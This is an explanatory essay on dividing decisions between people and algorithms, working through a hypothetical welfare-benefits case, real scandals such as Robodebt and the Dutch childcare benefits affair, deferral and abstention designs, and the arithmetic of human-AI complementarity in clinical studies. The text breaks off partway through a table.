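# Dividing decisions between people and algorithms, and the role of inclusive design

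## Automated decision systems and the people in them

An automated decision system is software that makes, or contributes to, a decision about a person or case. Welfare agencies use such systems to check claims, hospitals to read scans, employers to sort job applicants and banks to approve credit. Some use machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases which features tend to go with which outcome. Others follow rules written by people, and a badly written rule can do as much damage as a badly trained model. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, counts both kinds as automated decision systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

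In many of these settings, a person works alongside the software. This raises questions about who handles which part of the decision, whether the two decide better together than either would alone, and for which people the decisions are better. A hypothetical example helps define the terms.

### One application, from form to appeal

Marta cleans offices for two firms, and her hours change from week to week. She applies to her city's benefits office for help with childcare costs. On the form, she lists her income, her household, her recent addresses and her earlier claims, and the office adds payroll records from the tax authority. One of the firms reports its wages a month late, so the payroll records don't match her form, which is correct.

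The model's builders then took 4,000 old applications that the office's investigators had examined. For each one, they recorded what the form contained and whether the investigators had found a "serious error", a term that covers a forgotten payslip as well as a lie. A learning program then searched for the combination of features that best separated applications with serious errors from the rest. Applications that nobody had investigated were not used in the training.

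The model computes a score of 78 from Marta's data. This means that her application resembles the bad old files more closely than 78 of every 100 applications do, not that there is a 78 per cent chance she is cheating. The office's managers have set the cut-off at 70, so the model flags 30 files in every 100. Suppose that 10 in every 100 contain a serious error and that 8 of those are among the 30 flagged. Then 22 families face a check they did not need, and 2 bad files are missed. If the managers raised the cut-off to 90, the model would flag only 10 files, of which perhaps 5 would be bad. This would spare 17 families a needless check but miss 3 more bad files. The managers cannot determine which cut-off is better by mathematics alone.

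Ruth, the caseworker, sees a red band on her screen with advice to hold payment and investigate. The reasons listed below it are an income mismatch and three addresses in two years. The late payroll reports do not appear because the system has no field for them. The file contains a letter from Marta's employer about her changing hours. Ruth accepts the advice. She has ten minutes, and she can override the advice (make a final decision that departs from it) only if she writes out a reason.

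The investigators find the same mismatch the model found and refuse the claim. Marta appeals and sends in her payslips. Nine weeks after the first decision, another official compares the dates, spots the lag and pays her the arrears, but the nursery has already given the place to another child. Unless somebody also corrects the old record, Marta's file will enter next year's training data as an example of a serious error.

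The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how caseworkers in Amsterdam pass suspicious welfare applications to an investigations department. The department's staff can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

### Full automation, decision support and the three parties

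If the office removed Ruth's step and automatically sent a letter stopping payment for every score above 70, the decision would be fully automated. The software's output would take effect before anyone had considered the case. A person might still review it on appeal, but Marta would have to start the appeal after her payments had already stopped. In decision support, the algorithm advises and a person makes the final decision. The distinction also matters in law, because European data-protection rules treat decisions differently when no person takes a real part in them.

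The line between the two is less sharp at Ruth's desk than on an organisation chart. Before she opens the file, other people have already chosen which data to collect, what counts as an error, where to set the cut-off and which reasons to show on the screen. The EDPS does not call decision support automated, but it recommends that wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should presume automation and guard against errors accordingly.

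People with formal authority to overrule an algorithm may have little power to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of help. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. According to the EDPS, some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides. For advisers under those managers, decision support worked much like full automation.

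Marta's case involves three parties. The *designer* is whoever shapes the system, which includes the managers who set the cut-off and the caseload as well as the firm that builds the model. The *decision-maker* is the person who uses the system and decides, here Ruth. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about, here Marta. Each knows something the others don't. The designer knows how often the model is wrong across thousands of files but has met none of the applicants. Ruth sees one file at a time and seldom learns how her decisions turned out. Marta knows exactly why her income looks odd, but she may not know that a score exists.

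### Why keep a person in the process

Ruth's ten minutes cost money, and one can defend the expense on three quite different grounds.

One reason to involve a person is accuracy. Ruth can read a letter that the model has no field for, so she may catch errors that the model cannot. An office could test this by counting wrong decisions with and without her. The EDPS states that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

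Accountability is a separate reason for Ruth's role. When the state refuses someone money, somebody ought to be able to give the reasons, answer for them and correct the decision if it is wrong. That reason would hold even if a careful count showed that Ruth made the decisions no more accurate.

Involving a person may also make decisions easier to accept. People may accept a refusal more readily if it comes from someone who has listened to them, and voters may tolerate a scoring system more readily if they believe a person is responsible for it. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists a similar goal, greater trustworthiness, among the possible aims of the human task, alongside risk reduction and accuracy.

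These grounds are easy to confuse, and a design can serve one while failing another. If the office cuts Ruth's time to forty seconds and adds a box for her signature, every decision has a name attached, so accountability looks secure, but Ruth can catch almost no errors. When a decision goes wrong, she gets the blame, although the managers took away her chance of preventing it. The EDPS warns against using staff as scapegoats in this way, and points to aviation, where the phrase "pilot error" often hides poor training or a badly designed cockpit.

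If an office offered every flagged applicant a twenty-minute interview but forbade caseworkers to depart from the algorithm's score, applicants might feel better treated. The decisions would stay the same, however, and people would accept wrong refusals more quietly, which is arguably worse than having them complain. If a caseworker could override the score but her overrides were wrong more often than right, taking that power away would raise accuracy, but it would also leave applicants with nobody who could answer them.

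### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting the algorithm's advice when it is wrong, as Ruth did with Marta. Under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Ruth does this a month later, when the model flags a house painter whose bank records show a second income that his form leaves out. She has dealt with him for years and likes him, so she overrides the flag and pays. In the spring the office discovers the income and asks him to repay €4,000 that he has already spent. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Ruth would have had to reject the model's advice about Marta and follow it about the painter, so a general policy of trusting or distrusting the model would have failed in one of the two cases.

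Applying any of these terms requires knowing the right answer, which cannot be inferred from how often people agree with a machine. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That could be large-scale over-reliance or sensible use of a good tool. Telling which requires knowing how often the recommendation was wrong.

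Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Before the office bought its model, Ruth treated an employer's letter as good proof of irregular hours. Now, when she reads the same sort of letter under a red band, she wonders whether the applicant forged it. The red band gives her almost no new reason to doubt the letter, because the band is based largely on the income mismatch that the letter explains.

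Automation bias is a habit of mind, while over-reliance is a kind of wrong decision that can happen without that bias. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally required to review the notices, but the EDPS reports that many approved them without proper review, under policies and performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. An employee trying to meet those targets might approve notices even if she thought the system was quite unreliable, so teaching her about automation bias would change very little.

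### Three meanings of inclusion

Calls for inclusive systems can refer to several things at once. In *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, Zowghi and da Rimini (2023) define inclusion as actively involving and representing relevant people with diverse attributes, both those who affect AI and those whom it affects. They divide these people into two broad groups: those who design, develop and deploy a system, and those who receive and use it. The second group makes sense for a music app, where the same person does both, but not for a benefits office, where Ruth uses the system and Marta receives the result. What is convenient for one may be bad for the other.

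Inclusion can mean designing tools that suit different kinds of decision-makers. One person may read a whole file before pressing a button, another may click first and back out if the result looks wrong, and a third may be unable to tell red from green. A screen that works well for one of them may cause problems for the others. Researchers use the term "inclusivity bug" for a fault that disadvantages some groups of users more than others.

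Inclusive design can also mean fair treatment of people the model handles badly. Few of the 4,000 old files came from parents with two employers and shifting hours, so the model is least accurate for applicants like Marta. A better screen would make her score easier for every caseworker to read, but it would not correct the score. The term *inclusive design* covers both making a system usable by people with different abilities, backgrounds and ways of working and ensuring that it treats them fairly.

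The remaining meaning is *participation*, which gives affected people a say in whether and how an agency builds a system. The EDPS calls this "a seat at the table". Parents in Marta's position could have told the designers about late payroll reports. They could also have said that the office should not score applicants at all. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients and advocates raised that objection to the city's fraud model, but the city piloted it anyway.

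Success on one measure of a decision system is not evidence of success on another. A redesigned screen may attract more users and please them more, and consultation may make a system more acceptable to the people it scores, without changing the number of wrong refusals. Wider use, satisfaction and acceptance may each be worth having, but showing that decisions have improved requires comparing them with the right answers.

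### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The office used a model that scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Amnesty's researchers found "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" among the model's categories, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. The parliamentary inquiry behind the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) blamed laws that erased the difference between fraud and error, agencies that acted unlawfully, and administrative courts that knew of the devastating results and ignored them. A more accurate score would not have fixed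 these problems. Families fell into debt and lost their homes, and the government resigned in 2021. Courts also removed children from affected families, more than 1,600 by one DutchNews.nl count and 3,104 by another, in DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), though neither count establishes that the scandal caused each removal. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 of 69,577 applicants as victims and awarded them about €40,400 each on average, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The redress operation had by then cost some €6.9 billion, the government told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Sources close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, but the ministry replied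 that nobody could draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, and Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions to the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

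## Ways of dividing a decision between a person and an algorithm

### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) sets out how Fitts and nine other psychologists would divide the work of American air-traffic control between people and machines. They judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns under changing conditions, improvising, recalling relevant experience and reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. They judged machines better at fast or forceful movement, routine repetition and computation. Engineers still call this comparison the Fitts list. Taken literally, it means each task should go to whichever performs it better.

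Part of Fitts's 1951 list is out of date. No machine at the time could reason from cases to a rule, but a program that learns the signs of a serious error from 4,000 old benefit files does something close to that. Fitts had warned that nobody could foresee the machines that engineers would build.

The report's doubts about people as monitors have held up better. People who watch a machine through long quiet periods get bored and inattentive, and someone who has not been following the air traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. Fitts therefore proposed that machines should monitor people, for instance with equipment that prevents anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. In a benefits office, software might similarly stop Ruth, the caseworker, from refusing a claim while a letter in the file is unopened.

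*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) starts from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A list of abilities, by contrast, treats a job as separate tasks and assumes that a person who loses some of them will do the rest as before. The paper divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. A designer can set each stage anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. In Ruth's office, software fetches the payroll records and computes the score, so the early stages are highly automated. It also recommends a decision, but nothing happens until she acts. The model's main tests for a given level of automation are its effects on people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

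### Advice first

In the most common form of decision support, the person sees the algorithm's recommendation before forming a view, then accepts or overrides it. Ruth handled Marta's application for childcare costs this way. This approach is quick and lets her use evidence the model lacks, such as the employer's letter.

Checking an algorithm's recommendation can fail because the person starts from a conclusion. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, calls this backward reasoning, in which the person works back from a finished output to the facts that might justify it. The paper argues that designers who mean to support a person's analysis often automate it by accident. This makes the decision-maker a passive supervisor, a role much like the one Fitts thought people filled badly.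 The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. One alternative it discusses is software that lists evidence for and against each possible conclusion without recommending one. The person then does more of the weighing, although the software still chooses the evidence.

### Human judgement first

The office could reverse the order. Ruth would read the file, record a provisional decision, and only then see the score and decide whether to change it. She would have to analyse every file herself, which takes longer, but the office would have a record of what she thought before and after the advice. Without that record, nobody can tell whether she agreed with the model or deferred to it. Some designers use this order to prompt people to think first.

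The danger here is that people become attached to their own answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave its final answer. The teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a correct suggestion, and in 1.7 per cent of cases they dropped a right answer for a wrong one. But when one of the two agents agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5 per cent of their opportunities to correct it. If an algorithm made the same mistake as Ruth, she would have a reason to stop looking.

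The low overall rates probably make the arrangement look better than it would be in ordinary work. The players were keen, the teams could discuss each question, and the question writers had aimed for questions where each side's strengths made up for the other's weaknesses. A caseworker with ten minutes and no colleague to consult has none of these advantages.

### The algorithm as a filter

A filter sorts all the cases and sends only some of them to a person, who decides those in full, while nobody looks at the others. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation on Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm removes the posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. A benefits office also uses a filter if it pays every low-scoring application automatically and sends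 the flagged ones to caseworkers.

The filter's errors among the files nobody reviews are therefore hard to find. The 2 bad files in every 100 that Ruth's office failed to flag would get through even if she made no mistakes. If the office trains its next model only on files that somebody investigated, any type of error that the filter always clears will be missing from the training data, and the next model will clear it too. The office can guard against this by sending caseworkers a random sample of the cleared files, though they would then spend time on applications that are mostly fine.

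Seeing only flagged files may also change how a person judges. In Ruth's office, serious errors occur in 10 per cent of all files but in about 27 per cent of the flagged ones. A caseworker who sees only the flagged files could easily come to think that more than a quarter of all applicants make serious errors.

### Deferral

A filter usually sorts cases by the algorithm's score alone. Deferral also takes account of how good the person is. The algorithm decides a case unless the person would be expected to do better, after allowing for the cost of the person's time. Written out, the rule is to refer case *x* when

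*L*(person, *x*) + *c*(*x*) < *L*(model, *x*)

*L*(person, *x*) is the person's expected loss on a case like *x*. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each mistake the person might make by the harm that mistake does, then add up the results. *L*(model, *x*) is the model's expected loss, calculated the same way, and *c*(*x*) is the cost of the person's time, in the same units.

Suppose a model is right on 70 per cent of complex applications and a caseworker on 85 per cent, that any wrong decision does €400 worth of harm, and that the caseworker's time costs €20 per application. The model's expected loss on a complex application is 0.30 × €400, or €120. The caseworker's is 0.15 × €400, or €60, and her time brings it to €80, so the office should refer the application to her. If her time cost €70, the total would be €130 and the office should let the model decide, even though she is right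 more often. The office can also count a wrong refusal as more harmful than a wrong payment, which will change whether the model or the caseworker should decide some applications.

Researchers have studied programs that decline to answer when they are unsure since at least 1970. In this older approach, called rejection learning, the program incurs a fixed penalty for declining a case, regardless of who then decides it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty with the decision-maker's own loss on each case. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If deferral depended only on the model's uncertainty, these cases would go to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide. Rejection learning is the special case in which the person performs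 equally well on every case.

The simplest version in Madras and colleagues has two cut-offs. The office might pay automatically below a score of 40, refuse automatically above 95 and send everything in between to Ruth. This is learning to defer because a program sets the cut-offs based on the errors of the whole system, including Ruth's.

Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to train a program to predict and refer together. They treat referral as one more answer, alongside "pay" and "investigate". For each past case, training rewards the program for giving the right answer, and also for referring if the expert got that case right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for each option becomes proportional to its chance of being correct. For the complex application above, the likelier answer has a chance of 0.70, the other answer 0.30 and the caseworker 0.85. Dividing each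 by their sum, 1.85, gives outputs of about 38, 16 and 46 per cent. Referral has the highest output, so the file goes to the caseworker. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this training method leads to the best rule in general. When all errors count equally and the person's time is ignored, that rule is to refer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right.

One could instead train the model first, estimate its confidence and the expert's separately, and compare the two. That also works if the model is flexible enough, but a simple model trained on every case may fit none of them well. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, one of which the expert always gets right. A model trained together with the referral rule can fit only the other group.

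### Routing 1,000 applications

Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications, of which 800 are simple and 200 complex. A model is right on 95 per cent of the simple ones and 70 per cent of the complex ones, while a caseworker is right on 88 and 85 per cent. Perfect routing would send every simple application to the model and every complex one to the caseworker.

| Arrangement | Simple files right | Complex files right | Total right |
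|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Caseworker alone | 704 | 170 | 874 |
| Perfect routing | 760 | 170 | 930 |
| Imperfect routing | 754 | 161 | 915 |

Files are not labelled "simple" or "complex", so the program has to predict which they are from the form. The last row shows the result if it refers 10 per cent of the simple files by mistake and fails to refer 30 per cent of the complex ones. Accuracy is 7 percentage points lower on the 80 simple files sent to the caseworker, which means between 5 and 6 fewer correct decisions, and 15 points lower on the 60 complex files left with the model, which means 9 fewer. These errors remove about half of the possible gain, and the caseworker reads 220 files to produce 15 extra correct decisions.

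If the program mistakenly referred 300 simple files instead of 80, the gain would disappear. Referring files at random would be worse than using the model alone, because most files are simple and the model is better at those. The value of deferral therefore depends heavily on how well the program separates simple files from the rest.

### Where deferral fails

Sorting questions well between people and a model requires a good estimate of when the model is wrong, and the model's own confidence may not provide one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) asked more than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and detecting deception. They then tried several routing rules. The simplest sent a question to people whenever the model's confidence fell below a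 cut-off. Another also required the people to be confident enough in their own answer.

On 952 test questions, the model alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the people's majority answer 49.9 per cent. The best method of routing questions between them reached 69.3 per cent, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so routing had little room to improve on the model. The model's confidence also poorly predicted which questions those were. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The participants were not specialists, and an office with expert staff and a weaker model would have more to gain from routing.

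An office also needs past cases for which it has both the caseworker's decision and the right answer. Such data are scarce, so Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers, and many of the experts in Mozannar and Sontag's tests were synthetic too. Unlike a simulated caseworker, a real one gets tired, and may no longer be right 85 per cent of the time if the model takes all the easy files and leaves only hard ones. Referral can also help one group of applicants and harm another, depending on whom the caseworkers misjudge.

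Later work goes beyond the setting of one model and one fixed expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces extensions to several experts, to numerical predictions and to a population of decision-makers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) adds a budget, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) combines referral with advice to the expert who receives the case. A benefits office with forty caseworkers on rotating shifts looks more like these settings than the original one.

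People can do the routing themselves by deciding in advance which cases the algorithm may settle alone. In another part of the trivia tournaments, teams could mute an AI agent to stop it from answering for them, but they had to decide without knowing what its answer would be. Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. But 73 per cent of the muting decisions came later than ideal, often after the agent had lost the team points.

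### When the algorithm gives no advice

In deferral, the algorithm decides the cases it doesn't pass to a person. An office that wants Ruth to decide every case can use a related arrangement called abstention. For each file, she sees either the algorithm's recommendation or a note that there isn't one. Abstention is meant to improve the advice she does get, but better advice helps only if she is willing to use it.

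Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when an AI sometimes withholds advice in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They recruited 600 people online and analysed 455, each of whom made eight decisions about personal finance. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but the researchers randomly picked two of the four middle questions to show "No advice available". Both groups received advice on the last two questions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

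Among the 30 per cent or so who rated their own financial skill highest, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2 to 53.3 per cent. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. The "experts" here were self-rated and had no credentials. People's reactions varied with how skilled they thought they were, but not with their actual accuracy on the questions.

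Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it produced a gain. Among self-rated experts who started with a wrong answer, acceptance fell from 56.7 to 41.4 per cent over the session when they received advice every time, but rose slightly, from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent, in the abstention group. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to people not having to weigh up one recommendation after another, and self-rated experts in the abstention group reported less mental strain. But they estimate that lower strain explains only about 2 percentage points of the increase, so most of it remains unexplained.

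The AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. The study therefore could not show whether abstention also makes people more willing to accept bad advice. In an exploratory analysis, abstention improved final accuracy more for self-rated experts than for other participants, which is some sign of better decisions. A benefits office would still need to repeat the test with a model that is sometimes wrong, and to analyse the results for confident and hesitant caseworkers separately, because an average over both could hide opposite effects.

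### A shortlist of options

The algorithm can also offer several answers and leave the choice to the person. For Marta's file, Ruth might see two possible explanations of the income mismatch, a forgotten payslip and an undeclared job, each with a few lines of reasoning. She then picks one or writes her own. Unlike a single recommendation, a shortlist shows her that the question is open. But this shortlist omits the true explanation, a late payroll report, and two wrong suggestions can narrow her thinking as much as one.

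Xu and colleagues tested shortlists on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 test questions, people working alone were right 28.4 per cent of the time, and people with the shortlist were right 38.3 per cent of the time. The model alone scored 37.7 per cent, less than one question behind people with the shortlist.

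The shortlist raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions the model had got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. The suggestions helped most when they reduced the checking people had to do, for example by pointing to one hypothesis in a long text. On tedious questions, people used wrong suggestions as a shortcut. They also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. A shortlist that people treat as a single recommendation has most of the weaknesses of giving advice first.

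### Splitting a task into subtasks

An office can divide the work within each case instead of dividing the cases. Software might compare Marta's addresses and add up her wages, while Ruth reads the employer's letter and judges whether it explains the mismatch. She sees the parts of the case and decides those that need her, and either she or the software combines the answers.

Xu and colleagues tried this on the same low-confidence questions. GPT-5-mini broke each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them. It passed a subtask to a person when its confidence was below 0.8, which happened about a fifth of the time. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. Because the model made the final decision, a benefits office that copied the design would no longer be using decision support.

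Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that required searching for facts, by 25 on questions about long texts and by 18 on a set of very hard academic questions. It fell by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and did not change on any of the three deception tests. Each figure is based on a small share of the 122 questions, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

The failure on deception is easier to interpret. When the model was asked to judge whether an AI in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, it produced subtasks about gardening and none about the AI's behaviour. Participants could not correct this by answering their subtasks well. Splitting Marta's case could fail in the same way if the software listed every check on her income but no check on whether the payroll data were up to date.

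The shortlist helped mainly where the model was already right, but splitting the work did not show this pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because participants answered subtasks without seeing the model's answers, but elsewhere the paper describes a screen that did show them. Until this inconsistency is resolved, the result gives little support for hiding the model's answers from caseworkers.

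### The wider design space

All these arrangements concern what the person and the software exchange, and in what order. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) calls this interaction and treats it as only one of six elements that shape how well the two decide together. The others are the social and organisational context, the designers' assumptions about how people make decisions, the people who take part, the AI's capabilities, and how the organisation evaluates the result.

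Several of the failures in Marta's case lie outside interaction. The missing payroll field belongs to the AI's capabilities, which for Turchi and colleagues include access to the right data and the match between the real problem and the one the software solves. Ruth's ten minutes per file are part of the context. If the office's designers assume that caseworkers weigh evidence like statisticians, they may give Ruth a probability when a comparable past case would help her more. The people matter too. In the abstention experiment, withholding the AI's advice seems to have affected confident and less confident users differently. An office that counts only files closed per day will not notice whether any arrangement has reduced wrong refusals.

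The elements of the scheme also constrain one another. Having the person judge first makes little sense where the context allows only forty seconds per file, and deferral needs an evaluation that records whether the person or the algorithm was right. Turchi and colleagues developed the scheme from workshop discussions and existing research, but did not test whether designers who use it build better systems. It works as a checklist of things to examine before choosing an arrangement, but it does not rank the arrangements.

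## When person and algorithm together beat either alone

The usual argument for decision support is that a person and an algorithm will judge better together than either would alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or synergy. Suppose Ruth is right on 75 of every 100 files, the model on 85, and the two together on 80. If her office compared only her work before and after it bought the model, it would report a success, since she now makes five fewer mistakes. But letting the model decide alone would have avoided another five. Improvement over the person alone is called augmentation. Many studies measure only that, and do not check whether the pair also does better than the algorithm, as complementarity requires.

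### The eight reliance patterns

To find out where a person and an algorithm gain or lose accuracy together, one needs to know whether the person's first judgement, the algorithm's advice and the final decision were each right in every case. The eight possible combinations are called reliance patterns. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) write each pattern as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The counts below come from two of the seven clinical studies they analysed.

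| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the person ended up right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | The person kept a wrong answer against right advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The person gave up a wrong answer for right advice | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
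| 101 | The person kept a right answer against wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the person ended up wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 | 6,464 |

If Ruth had written down "pay" before she saw the red band on Marta's file, that case would be a 100. The case of the house painter, whom she paid despite a correct flag, would be a 010.

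Researchers name these patterns inconsistently. Campagner and colleagues call 011 "beneficial over-reliance", although accepting right advice is not normally called over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes. The oldest counts both 100 and 000 as over-reliance, even though the advice in a 000 case did no damage because the person was already wrong. A newer scheme leaves out the cases where person and algorithm agreed and reports two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the advice was right, or 011 divided by the sum of 011 and 010. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they kept when the advice was wrong, or 101 divided by the sum of 101 and 100. In the knee study, relative AI reliance was 16 per cent and relative self-reliance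 was 91 per cent, so the radiologists were very good at resisting bad advice but rarely accepted good advice when their first answer was wrong.

Both rates depend on the person's first judgement, so 20 of the 22 experiments asked for it before showing the advice. Asking first may have affected the results.

### The condition for beating both

Campagner and colleagues prove that the pair is more accurate than both its members exactly when two inequalities hold:

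*P*(101) − *P*(010) > *P*(110) − *P*(001)

*P*(011) − *P*(100) > *P*(110) − *P*(001)

Here *P*(101) is the share of all cases that show pattern 101, and likewise for the others. The left side of the upper line is the share of cases in which the person rightly overrode the algorithm with their own answer, minus the share in which they wrongly did. The left side of the lower line is the share in which the person switched to right advice, minus the share in which they switched to wrong advice. The right side, which is the same in both lines, covers cases where the person and algorithm gave the same answer but the final decision differed. It is the share in which a right answer became wrong, minus the share in which a wrong answer became right.

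The proof needs only subtraction. The pair is right in the four patterns that end in 1, which are 001, 011, 101 and 111. The algorithm is right in the four with a 1 in the middle, which are 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the algorithm's total from the pair's cancels 011 and 111 and leaves

*P*(001) + *P*(101) − *P*(010) − *P*(110).

The pair beats the algorithm when this is above zero, which is the upper inequality rearranged. The person is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111, and subtracting those from the pair's total gives the lower inequality in the same way. So overrides determine whether the pair beats the algorithm, and switches determine whether it beats the person. A person who accepts the advice can do no better than the algorithm on that case, so the pair can beat the algorithm only if the person sometimes overrides it.

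An office could make the right side zero by having its software request a second decision only when the person and the algorithm disagree. To beat either alone, the pair would then need only more good overrides than bad ones and more good switches than bad ones.

The two inequalities follow from counting and would hold in any data, so the clinical data do not test them, although Campagner and colleagues present those data as an empirical validation of the framework. The clinical studies can, however, show which of the terms causes the trouble.

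### One pair that failed and one that succeeded

In the knee study, 12 Italian radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. Across 1,548 judgements, the radiologists alone were right 76 per cent of the time, the AI alone 80 per cent, and the radiologists with the AI's help 77 per cent.

We can use counts instead of shares because every term has the same divisor. For overrides, 202 − 238 is −36, and the right side is 11 − 1, or 10. The upper inequality therefore fails by 46 cases, which is how far the pair's 1,196 correct judgements fell short of the AI's 1,242. For switches, 46 − 21 is 25, which is more than 10, so the radiologists improved on their own unaided score by 15 cases.

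The colorectal study was larger. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) asked 21 endoscopists in five countries to diagnose bowel lesions from 504 short videos, and checked the diagnoses against laboratory analysis of the tissue. The study used a real AI tool. The endoscopists alone scored 77 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent. Overrides give 954 − 251 = 703, and switches give 827 − 540 = 287. The right side is 173 − 245 = −72, so both inequalities hold comfortably.

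How far the pair beat the AI depends on how the AI is scored. On about 71 of the 504 videos, the typical endoscopist found the AI's output uncertain or did not notice it, and the 73 per cent figure treats all of these as errors. Reverberi and colleagues report that the AI was right on 84.9 per cent of the rest. If it had guessed on those 71 or so videos and been right on half of them, it would have scored about 80 per cent, roughly level with the pair. An uncertain output is not a wrong diagnosis, and it can still help a doctor, who then knows to rely on her own judgement.

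The AI may not have caused all the changes of mind. Every endoscopist judged the videos without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it, but no comparison group judged them twice without it. In 173 cases an endoscopist switched from a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI was right. Judgements evidently change from one viewing to the next, so some of the 827 switches to the AI's correct diagnosis would probably have happened anyway. Random changes should not raise overall accuracy, though practice might.

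### Was it a "dominance trap"?

The person and algorithm together were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven studies. The table shows each party's accuracy and how often people rejected correct advice or accepted wrong advice when the advice contradicted their first answer.

| Study | Person | AI | Pair | Kept a wrong answer against right advice | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice |
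|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 238 of 284 (84%) | 21 of 223 (9%) |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 102 of 173 (59%) | 12 of 83 (14%) |
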